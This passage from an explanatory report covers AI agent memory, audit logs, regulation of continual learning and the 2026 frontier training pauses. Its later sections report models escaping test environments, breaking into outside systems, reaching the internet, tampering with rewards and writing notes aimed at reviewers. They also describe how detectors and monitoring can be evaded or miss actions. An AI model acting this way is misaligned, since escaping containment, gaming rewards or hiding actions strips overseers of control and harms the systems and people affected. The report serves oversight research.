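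The manager then tells the assistant not to pay for goods that customers broke themselves. It follows this rule until the session ends. On Saturday it starts from the same state as before and pays for another dropped kettle. If five customers a day report such accidents, it can repeat the mistake five times a day until somebody changes its instructions.

### What memory offers an overseer

DeChant worries about the risks of episodic memory, but he also sees four safety benefits in it. The first is monitoring. Agents will increasingly do work where nobody can watch every step, such as running a power grid, so people will have to rely on them to remember and report what they did. He thinks a well-designed memory could be more useful than a plain activity log, because people could ask the agent questions about what it remembers. The manager could ask whether the assistant had ever paid the same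 customer twice, or how one refund differed from the others.

Memory could also help people control an agent. A government could inspect an agent's memories to check that a buyer was keeping a promise to use it only for peaceful purposes. An owner could choose which past events the agent may draw on when it plans. Memory could help people explain an agent's actions too, since they need an accurate history of what it did. DeChant would like that history to include what the agent perceived and something about its internal state, such as the goal it was pursuing. His fourth benefit is that people can withhold an agent's own history from it more easily than they can withhold public information.

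Relying on an agent's own report has a weakness, because the report may be wrong even when the record exists. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, tested the memory of five commercial assistants using invented users. In one test, Microsoft's Copilot denied having a user's date of birth when asked for it directly, then revealed it when the request was worded differently. The denial may not have been deliberate, since the software may have failed to find the record the first time.

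### Testing DeChant's four principles

DeChant proposes four principles for building episodic memory safely:

1. People should be able to interpret the memories.
2. Users should be able to add and delete them.
3. Users should be able to detach them from the rest of the system.
4. The agent should not be able to edit them.

People can interpret a video or a written note directly, but DeChant expects that full recordings will often be too large to store and search. He expects agents to compress them, so people will depend on summaries or answers that software produces from the compressed version. He would accept this if the answers were accurate and covered whatever the person monitoring the agent needed to know. That is hard to check unless someone has kept the original conversation to compare with the summary.

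Written notes can also leave out important facts. The note "Customer unhappy about kettle, refunded £40" is readable and true, but it omits the customer's admission that he dropped the kettle. In the MIST experiment, notes of this kind often kept the user's mistaken claim but left out the assistant's correction.

A readable note may also affect the AI's behavior less than a reader would expect. Joshi (2025), in *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough*, describes repeatedly telling ChatGPT to ask her questions one at a time. ChatGPT saved the instruction to its memories but did not reliably follow it. A manager who finds the right rule in the refund assistant's notes therefore still has to check what the assistant does.

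The principle that users can delete memories protects their privacy but also lets them destroy evidence. An employee who has persuaded the assistant to send refunds to his friends would have good reason to delete the conversation. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses new safety risks*, DeChant's 2026 restatement of his argument, says that "relevant governing authorities" might sometimes control the memories instead of users. It doesn't say when, and a shop has to decide this separately for its customers, employees and managers.

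Letting users add memories has a similar drawback. DeChant suggests giving an agent records of bad actions as warnings, which could be useful, but anyone who can add a warning can also add a false precedent. Users may also add memories by accident. Jarin and colleagues pasted text containing phrases such as "remember this" into conversations, as someone might when asking for help with an email. The share of the invented users' personal details that Copilot stored rose from 39.8% to 65.1%.

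Detachable memory is easier to achieve, since a store of notes outside the weights already qualifies. DeChant acknowledges, however, that keeping memory separate might limit what an agent can do with it. Human memories are spread across many parts of the brain. A system that stored its experience in a similar way might use it better, but its memories would be much harder to remove.

The rule against editing memories is the hardest to reconcile with useful agents. DeChant allows an agent to form a memory but not to change it afterwards, because an agent rewarded for its reported performance might alter the report instead of improving its work. If the shop judged the assistant by the assistant's own count of satisfied customers, the assistant could raise its score by rewriting a few complaints.

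But an agent that can never revise its notes will accumulate outdated ones. If the shop shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14, the assistant needs to stop using the old rule. The shop could let the assistant write a new note that replaces the old one, while separate software keeps both versions and the date of the change. Its memory would then be up to date, and the manager could still see which rule the assistant was using last month.

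### Records that the AI cannot read

The manager needs a record of Monday's payment, but the assistant does not need access to it. Similarly, investigators read an aeroplane's flight recorder after an accident, but pilots fly without consulting it. Much of the dispute about forgetting depends on this distinction, because showing that people need records does not by itself show that the AI needs them.

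The shop can add such a log, L, to Du's equations for an agent:

a = π(x, m; θ), where m = R(M, x)

L′ = L + (x, m, a, o, v)

Here m stands for the notes the assistant retrieves from its memory M. After each action, software outside the assistant adds an entry to the log L with the request, the retrieved notes, the action, the feedback o, and the version v of the model and its instructions. L does not appear in the first equation, so the log cannot affect the assistant's behaviour as long as the assistant cannot open it. The shop could clear M every night and keep L for a year.

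Denying the assistant access to the log preserves most of the safety benefit of a reset. The assistant cannot use the log to keep a lie consistent or to learn when audits happen, but the manager can compare what the assistant said on Monday with what it said on Tuesday. The log also stays intact when a user deletes a note from the assistant's memory or the assistant updates its notes.

The manager can also get a better explanation from the log than from the assistant's own account. If the weights are frozen, she can give a copy of the model the same request and notes and see what it does. Suppose it pays for the dropped kettle in 18 of 20 attempts, but in only 2 of 20 when she leaves out a note linking refunds with good ratings. She then has strong evidence that the note caused the payment. For the version that retrains, she would also need a copy of the weights from the day of the payment.

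Keeping the record away from the assistant makes it less likely to pass on private details. Jarin and colleagues gave Gemini access to email and used prompts designed to draw out what it had stored about a user. In 31.9% of tests, Gemini sent another person a stored detail that did not appear in the current conversation.

But the log still holds those details, and an employee or a hacker could misuse them. A customer may also ask the shop to delete everything about her when the manager or the law requires the shop to keep some of it. The shop can reduce this conflict by recording only what an investigation would need, limiting who can read it and setting a date for deletion. Some conflict will remain, because what the customer told the assistant may be the reason for the refund.

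Somebody also has to read the log. If the shop pays 200 refunds a day and the manager reads 20 at random, she has a 90% chance of missing any particular bad payment. Software can flag large or repeated refunds for her, but it will miss mistakes that nobody thought to look for. And if the assistant can search the folder that contains the log, the log is not separate from the assistant's memory.

### Corrections that have to last

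A log can show that the assistant keeps paying for dropped kettles, but the payments won't stop unless the correction affects later sessions. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* gives a simple example of the benefit. A person might tell an agent not to reverse two fields in a form. An agent that remembers the advice needs to hear it only once.

An experiment with robots suggests that memories of past mistakes can improve safety. *Learning Safe Robot Planning from Unsafe Experiences*, by Zhao, Du and An, describes a system that stores earlier safety violations and blocks a language model's new command if it finds a similar violation in the store. In preliminary tests, the safety rate was 94% with the system, compared with 52% without it, and the robot still completed 97% of its tasks.

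That system checks commands before the robot carries them out, so the result doesn't show that the model planning the actions must itself remember each violation. The shop could likewise have its payment software refuse any refund for a customer who has reported dropping the item. The assistant then couldn't break the rule even if it forgot the correction.

This works for rules that software can check, but not for advice such as "be gentler with customers who have just lost someone", because the assistant has to understand the advice and decide when it applies. The manager could put this kind of correction in the instructions the assistant receives at the start of every session. This would change M₀, the state to which each reset returns the assistant. The assistant would then keep the correction but still forget its customers every night.

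After several hundred corrections, the instructions may become too long or contradict one another. The shop could then move them to a database that the assistant can search but not edit, and have someone approve each addition. The database would be a form of long-term memory, and a mistake in it would affect every customer, so the shop should repeat its safety tests after each important change.

A correction can also reveal too much about how people check the assistant. If the manager says, "Ask for a photograph before paying more than £50, because we review those refunds," the assistant learns that smaller payments receive less attention. She can give the rule without the reason, but the assistant may still work out the threshold if she corrects it only on larger payments.

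### Memory controls in current assistants

Users of the main chat assistants can already view some of what the software remembers, delete it or turn memory off. The table compares four products, based mainly on 2026 documentation: OpenAI's memory page, Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* and Microsoft's pages for the workplace version of Copilot.

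| Assistant | Viewing | Deleting | Switching off | Temporary chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A summary that may omit details | One item at a time, or the whole summary | Yes, but past chats remain | Create no memories, but can use existing ones |
| Claude | A list of topics | One topic at a time, or everything | Users can pause memory or erase it | Do not enter memory or chat history |
| Gemini | Information the user asked it to save | One item at a time | Yes | Do not influence later chats |
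| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Saved memories | One item at a time | Yes, but saved memories remain | Administrators can still find them |

Claude comes closest to the first principle. Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, says users can read everything Claude remembers in a list of short files. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's summary is only a high-level view, and that the sources listed under an answer may not include everything that shaped it. Google says Gemini's label for answers that use saved information is occasionally wrong.

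All four products let users delete memories, but complete deletion can take several steps. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option makes the assistant less likely to bring something up but does not delete it. To remove a fact completely, a user may have to delete the saved memory, the original chat and any files that contain it, and disconnect apps such as Gmail. OpenAI may keep a log of deleted memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. In Claude, deleting a conversation does not delete the memories that came from it.

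The three assistants that build their own memories all edit them, contrary to the principle that an agent should not edit its memories. Claude updates its topics during a conversation, and ChatGPT continually revises its summary. Microsoft says Copilot merges related memories and updates outdated ones. These features make the assistants more useful, and a user can usually correct a bad edit if she notices. But a company investigating an assistant's past behaviour also needs to know what the memory contained at the time.

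The business versions provide only part of that history. Anthropic logs when an organisation's owner turns memory on or off, but not when a member edits a memory. Microsoft lets administrators search, export and delete employees' memories, but its audit log does not record memory actions. An investigator could therefore find the notes that exist today but could not tell which note influenced a decision last month.

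Microsoft's product roadmap entry *RM569612* (2026) describes a feature that would fill some of this gap by keeping earlier versions of Copilot's memories for security and compliance investigations. Copilot would continue to manage the active memories. In August, the feature was still in development and was planned for release in September. It closely resembles the arrangement in which the assistant revises its notes and the overseer keeps the history.

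Temporary chats already separate the two kinds of access in a simpler way. Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* says that the company keeps incognito chats for 30 days by default, although Claude cannot draw on them later. Organisations with business accounts can export them. Google saves Gemini conversations for up to 72 hours even when a user has turned off activity history. People at the company may therefore be able to read a temporary chat after the assistant can no longer recall it.

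### Do users understand the controls?

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 2,050 ChatGPT memories from 80 users and found that the system had created 96% of them without the user asking. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) cites earlier evidence that most people wrongly assume sensitive information stays within a single chat. People who believe this have little reason to look for a way to delete what was saved.

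*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), an interview study, found that users had differing ideas of how ChatGPT's memory works. A clearer settings page might help, but only if it shows what the assistant has stored. Jarin and colleagues tested this by mentioning 83 personal details for each invented user in ordinary conversations, without asking the assistants to remember them. They then deleted the chats but kept the saved memory, and compared what the settings displayed with what the assistants revealed when asked about each detail:

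| Assistant | Shown in the memory settings | Revealed by direct questions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 71% |
| Replika, a companion app | 39% | 48% |
| Claude | 25% | 25% |
| Copilot | None | 35% |
| Gemini | None | 30% |

The researchers also deleted everything, waited 48 hours and asked again. Claude gave a correct detail in 0.6% of its answers, down from 10.1% when they had deleted only the chats. Gemini's rate fell from 10.3% to zero. But ChatGPT's fell only from 35.0% to 26.7%, and Copilot's hardly changed, from 24.8% to 23.8%. In a second set of tests, which used pasted text, Copilot's rate fell from 33.3% to 1.9%, so its deletion may work inconsistently.

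These figures come from free accounts and only two invented users. The researchers chose unusual details to make lucky guesses unlikely. They waited 48 hours, which may have been too short, since OpenAI says that deletion can take time. The tests therefore cannot distinguish slow deletion from failed deletion. Either way, a user who deletes a memory may be wrong to assume that it is gone immediately.

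Rules that apply before the assistant stores anything may suit people better than deletion afterwards. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 179 cases in which 146 people had wanted an AI to forget something. They sorted the information into 15 categories. Some, such as moments of emotional vulnerability, go beyond the usual legal definitions of sensitive data. They then built FENCE, which lets a user choose categories once and keeps any conversation containing that kind of information out of long-term memory. The assistant can still use the information in the current chat.

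Fifteen people tried both FENCE and ordinary deletion, and said FENCE was easier to use, more trustworthy and clearer about what the assistant would remember. All of them had previously wanted an AI to forget something, so they may have been more willing than most users to set up rules. But FENCE addresses a weakness of temporary chats, which protect a conversation only if the user chooses that mode before it starts.

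Joshi proposes treating memory as a "governance surface", a part of the technology through which companies, policymakers and civil society can give users more influence over how assistants behave. She argues that people can understand a stored memory much more easily than a change to a model's weights, and that they know their own circumstances best. For example, a user might let an assistant recall her health conversations when she asks for health advice, but never when it helps with her work. Joshi does not expect memory controls to be enough without other safeguards and wider oversight.

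Her proposal fits a personal assistant better than one that acts for a business. A customer should have some say over what the refund assistant remembers about them, but the manager also needs to stop it from storing a customer's claim that a refund is already approved. Microsoft says administrators cannot restrict what kinds of information Copilot stores in memory. A shop that wanted such a restriction would have to build it into its own system, and decide separately how long to keep the log of its assistant's actions.

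## How do regulators and developers restrict learning today?

The shop is free to change its rules about what the refund assistant learns. A company that sells software for reading medical scans has less freedom, because a regulator authorised the product after reviewing tests of a particular version.

### Locked and adaptive medical software

In a 2019 discussion paper, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defined a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result every time it receives the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process. A locked program given the same chest X-ray in March and in June will give the same answer both times, while an adaptive program might answer differently in June because it has learned from the scans in between.

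The note-keeping refund assistant has frozen weights, but it is not locked in this sense because its notes can change its answers. Many chat assistants also choose their words partly at random, so they can give different answers to the same question.

A locked program can still become less accurate if conditions at the hospital change. A program trained on one X-ray machine's images may miss more cases when the hospital buys a different machine. The manufacturer can retrain it, but a significant change to an authorised device has usually required another authorisation. This gives manufacturers a reason to put off improvements.

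### The FDA's change control plans

A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get approval for changes in advance. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* describes it as a substitute for seeking separate authorisation each time. The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects.

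Suppose a company makes software that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its plan might work like this:

1. **Describe the changes.** The company says it will retrain the software on images from new X-ray machines. The software's purpose will stay the same.
2. **Fix the method.** The company specifies where the images will come from, how it will retrain the software and which images it will keep back for testing. It also sets a pass mark, such as finding at least 90% of collapsed lungs without raising more false alarms than before.
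3. **Assess the effects.** A version that works better on new machines might work worse on old ones, so the company explains how it will check for this.
4. **Submit the plan.** The FDA reviews it as part of the application to sell the device.
5. **Retrain and test.** If a new version passes, the company can release it without another application. If it fails, hospitals keep the current version.
6. **Apply again for anything else.** Detecting tumours as well would fall outside this plan and need a new application. So, in general, would a change to the plan itself.

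The FDA guidance also covers labelling and quality controls, and includes a flowchart for deciding when a change needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

The company has to set the pass mark and the rules for repeating a test in advance, because a poor version can pass by luck. Suppose a retrained version really finds only 88% of collapsed lungs. If the company tests it on 500 X-rays that show a collapsed lung, the version has about a 9% chance of reaching a 90% pass mark. If the company tests ten equally poor versions, each on a new set of 500, the chance that at least one passes is over 60%.

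Caption Guidance, for example, a device that helps medical staff capture ultrasound images of the heart, has a change control plan. The FDA authorised the device in February 2020 and highlighted the manufacturer's use of the plan in its 2021 action plan for AI medical software.

These plans suit narrow devices, because the manufacturer can list the changes it expects and count the cases that a new version misses. They would be much harder to write for a general assistant that learns from every conversation. The shop could still apply the idea to part of the refund assistant's work, perhaps by letting it learn without approval which couriers are slow, but requiring the manager's approval and a new test before it changes its criteria for paying refunds.

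### Learning in flight

European aviation regulators have proposed a stricter rule. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) opened a three-month consultation on how companies should show that an AI system is trustworthy. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes this as the start of a rulemaking process, with a second proposal planned for 2026. In a statement quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says the framework prevents "adaptive or continuous learning in safety-related AI systems". The framework also initially limits how critical an AI system's job may be.

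A regulator might prefer software that doesn't learn in use because every copy stays the same. For example, if 200 aircraft each learned from their own flights, the airline would soon have 200 different versions of the software, and a fault in one might not exist in the others. If all 200 run the same frozen version, engineers who find a fault in one aircraft know to check the rest. But a fault nobody has found is also present in all 200.

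The rule concerns learning in operation, so a manufacturer could still retrain a system on the ground and seek approval for the new version. EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of its concept paper on AI, with comments due by 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. A developer can do this training in a simulator and then freeze the system, so the change does not necessarily mean learning in flight.

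The draft also covers "advanced automation", in which the user may be far away or absent. Freezing arguably matters more there, since nobody on the spot would notice if the system started to behave differently. EASA issued both documents as drafts for comment, so neither was binding when it appeared.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act allows high-risk systems to keep learning after release, under certain conditions. High-risk systems include many that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, and some that serve as safety components in regulated products. A refund assistant probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

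Article 15 deals with feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence the data it later learns from. Suppose a hiring system favours applicants from two universities. The company hires them and they do well, which reinforces the system's preference, even though there is no data on how the rejected applicants would have done. Developers of systems that continue to learn must eliminate the risk of such loops or reduce it as far as possible. The article also calls for protection, where appropriate, against attackers who tamper with training data.

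Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system that is substantially modified must undergo a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. A change does not count as a substantial modification if the developer planned it and documented it in the first assessment. This exception is similar to the FDA's approach, and is likewise hard to apply to learning that nobody can predict.

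Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, in logs that should help people identify risks and substantial modifications. But it doesn't explicitly require a copy of the weights after each update, and without one an investigator may be unable to reproduce a past decision.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, disregard its output and stop it. Continued learning makes oversight harder because a system's weaknesses may change after an overseer has learned them.

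None of these duties applies yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### How AI developers keep a way back

Developers of chat assistants follow a similar sequence, but no regulator approves each version. They collect data, retrain the model, test it, release it and keep the old version as a backup. OpenAI was able to withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update because it had kept the previous version.

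Developers also save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company returned to one in February 2026, after Claude Mythos Preview had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding many disclaimers to earn a reward intended for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks responsible and resumed from a checkpoint from before these habits began.

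Anthropic noticed the problem early, so it lost little by rolling the model back. A rollback discards everything the model has learned since the checkpoint, good and bad. If a law firm's model picked up a bad habit in its second month and nobody noticed until the twelfth, a rollback to remove the habit would also erase ten months of learning.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes it easier to keep the original model. Transformer compares it to adding a sticky note to a cookbook. The developer freezes a table of original weights, W, and trains a small addition to it:

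W′ = W + BA

B and A are much smaller than W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a B with 8 columns and an A with 8 rows hold 65,536 between them, about 0.4% as many. Deleting B and A restores the original model exactly, so an operator can undo the new learning without the problems of unlearning, as long as the software stored all of it in B and A.

According to Transformer, the method works for small updates but not for large changes in skill. Google already lets business customers adapt its Gemini models this way. Some models therefore already change after their developer has tested them, although an adapted version normally stays frozen while in use.

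### Tests and thresholds for a model that keeps changing

In an October 2026 column in Mint, the technology lawyer Rahul Matthan argues that continual learning would undermine current safety rules because a test before release shows only what a model could do on the day of the test. A law firm's model might later become exceptionally good at finding loopholes for criminals, and a hospital's model might learn which treatments could kill a patient without anyone noticing.

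A developer could respond by training copies of a model on several months of realistic legal or medical work before release, and testing them at intervals to see how they change. This would catch some common problems, but it could not cover every customer's data, and the limit on testing that *Hair-Trigger Alignment* describes would still apply to later updates.

Someone would therefore have to keep testing after release, which could be expensive. Suppose a developer has 10,000 business customers, each with a model that changes every day, and a safety test costs £50. Testing every new version would cost £500,000 a day. Testing each model once a month would cost £500,000 a month, but a harmful change could go unnoticed for weeks.

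Matthan also expects continual learning to weaken rules based on the computing power used in training. The AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per weight for each token. A model with a billion weights that learned from 10 million tokens a day would use:

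6 × 10⁹ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁶ operations a day

At that rate, it would take more than 450,000 years to reach the threshold, however much its behaviour changed in the meantime.

It is less clear that such a small model would become dangerous. Matthan expects small models to improve quickly, but the MIT experiment he cites is weak evidence. His argument is more convincing for a model that becomes expert in one harmful subject than for one that becomes generally powerful. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, though it would first have to find out how the model had changed.

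Matthan proposes dividing responsibility as the law does for electricity, where the supplier's liability ends at the customer's meter. Developers would have to build safeguards that keep working as the models continue to learn. After that, the businesses using the models would be strictly liable for any harm, whatever precautions they had taken.

The proposal would give a hospital a strong reason to watch what its model learns. But the hospital may not be able to tell what has changed in the weights, and the developer designed the learning process. Unlike a model that learns, electricity doesn't change with how a household uses it. The proposal also depends heavily on lasting safeguards, which researchers have so far shown mainly in small models.

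### The training pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Both companies paused some reinforcement learning on their unreleased models.

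OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains the company's first pause, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the date when its largest run restarted. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* announces the end of a later pause, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the dates from that announcement.

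| Company | Trigger | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Hugging Face attack and signs that its Astra model had critical hacking abilities | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | The same | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | The Claude incidents | Reinforcement learning on higher-risk tasks | Several weeks; most training had resumed by 31 August, but some tasks remained paused |
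| OpenAI | A model in training reached the internet in September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |

On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. The pauses limited what unreleased models could learn while the companies improved security and monitoring. They did not change the weights of models already in use, which were already frozen.

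OpenAI isolated training more strictly from the internet and extended its monitoring. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the report is a false alarm. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored activity uses.

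Anthropic built a detector for models that try to probe or escape their environment. It had to adapt the detector for use in training, because a model that loses reward whenever the detector catches it may learn to avoid detection instead of learning not to escape. Kumar and Garrabrant described a similar problem with human reviewers.

Anthropic had already imposed a different kind of freeze in April, when it stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month. It had been producing tasks faster than it could check them, and some rewarded cheating or were impossible to complete honestly. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use and reinstated them only after repairs.

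In November, Anthropic announced another delay, this time postponing the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, so that it could improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (UNN, 2026) reports that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

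Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable successors. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days. The delay slows a different kind of learning, in which a model with fixed weights speeds up the development of the next one.

### Evidence that the restrictions work

The AI Act's duties on high-risk systems don't apply yet, so they can't have prevented any harm. Change control plans are already in use. To measure their effect on safety, researchers could compare missed diagnoses and recalls between devices that manufacturers retrained under a plan and similar devices that stayed locked. They would also have to count the cases that a locked device missed while a better version was waiting for approval.

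In a published experiment relevant to its April freeze, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that it had found when reviewing real training. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. It also gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training did not misbehave as much, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

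The experiment is good evidence that removing flawed tasks can prevent harmful learning. It doesn't show how much harm the April freeze prevented, because it used only flawed tasks, while normal training mixed them with many sound ones. The freeze also didn't prevent the incidents Anthropic reported in July. The company suspects its checks may have prevented worse incidents, but acknowledges that flaws it missed may have contributed to the ones that happened. Human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. In its later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic says its tests before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe.

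OpenAI's record is also mixed. The company recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face attack in a test where models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model running without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra differed from the earlier model in many ways, so it is unclear from this test what the pause contributed.

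The first pause did not fix everything. In September, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, a model reached an outside chatbot from a training environment that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI had restarted its largest run under stricter rules about three weeks earlier.

During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents search for ways out of the training environment. The agents found vulnerabilities in almost every service that still connected it to the outside. OpenAI repaired the flaws and decided to train its most capable models without internet access for now. The pause was evidently useful because OpenAI found the flaws before resuming, though nobody knows whether a model in training would have exploited them.

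Outside confirmation is limited. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier that year. One could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

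It's also hard to tell how much useful progress the pauses delayed. OpenAI says its new security requirements brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, notes that Anthropic kept releasing products that autumn, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. A delay in pretraining would affect later models, so these releases don't show that the delay had no effect.

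The same commentary objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins. It accepts that Anthropic probably postponed something, because in its stock market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk, the company told investors about a delay of more than a month. An outside evaluator could settle the matter by recording the planned date in advance and checking the training logs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic has begun working with evaluators based inside the company. He originally proposed giving such evaluators access similar to an employee's.
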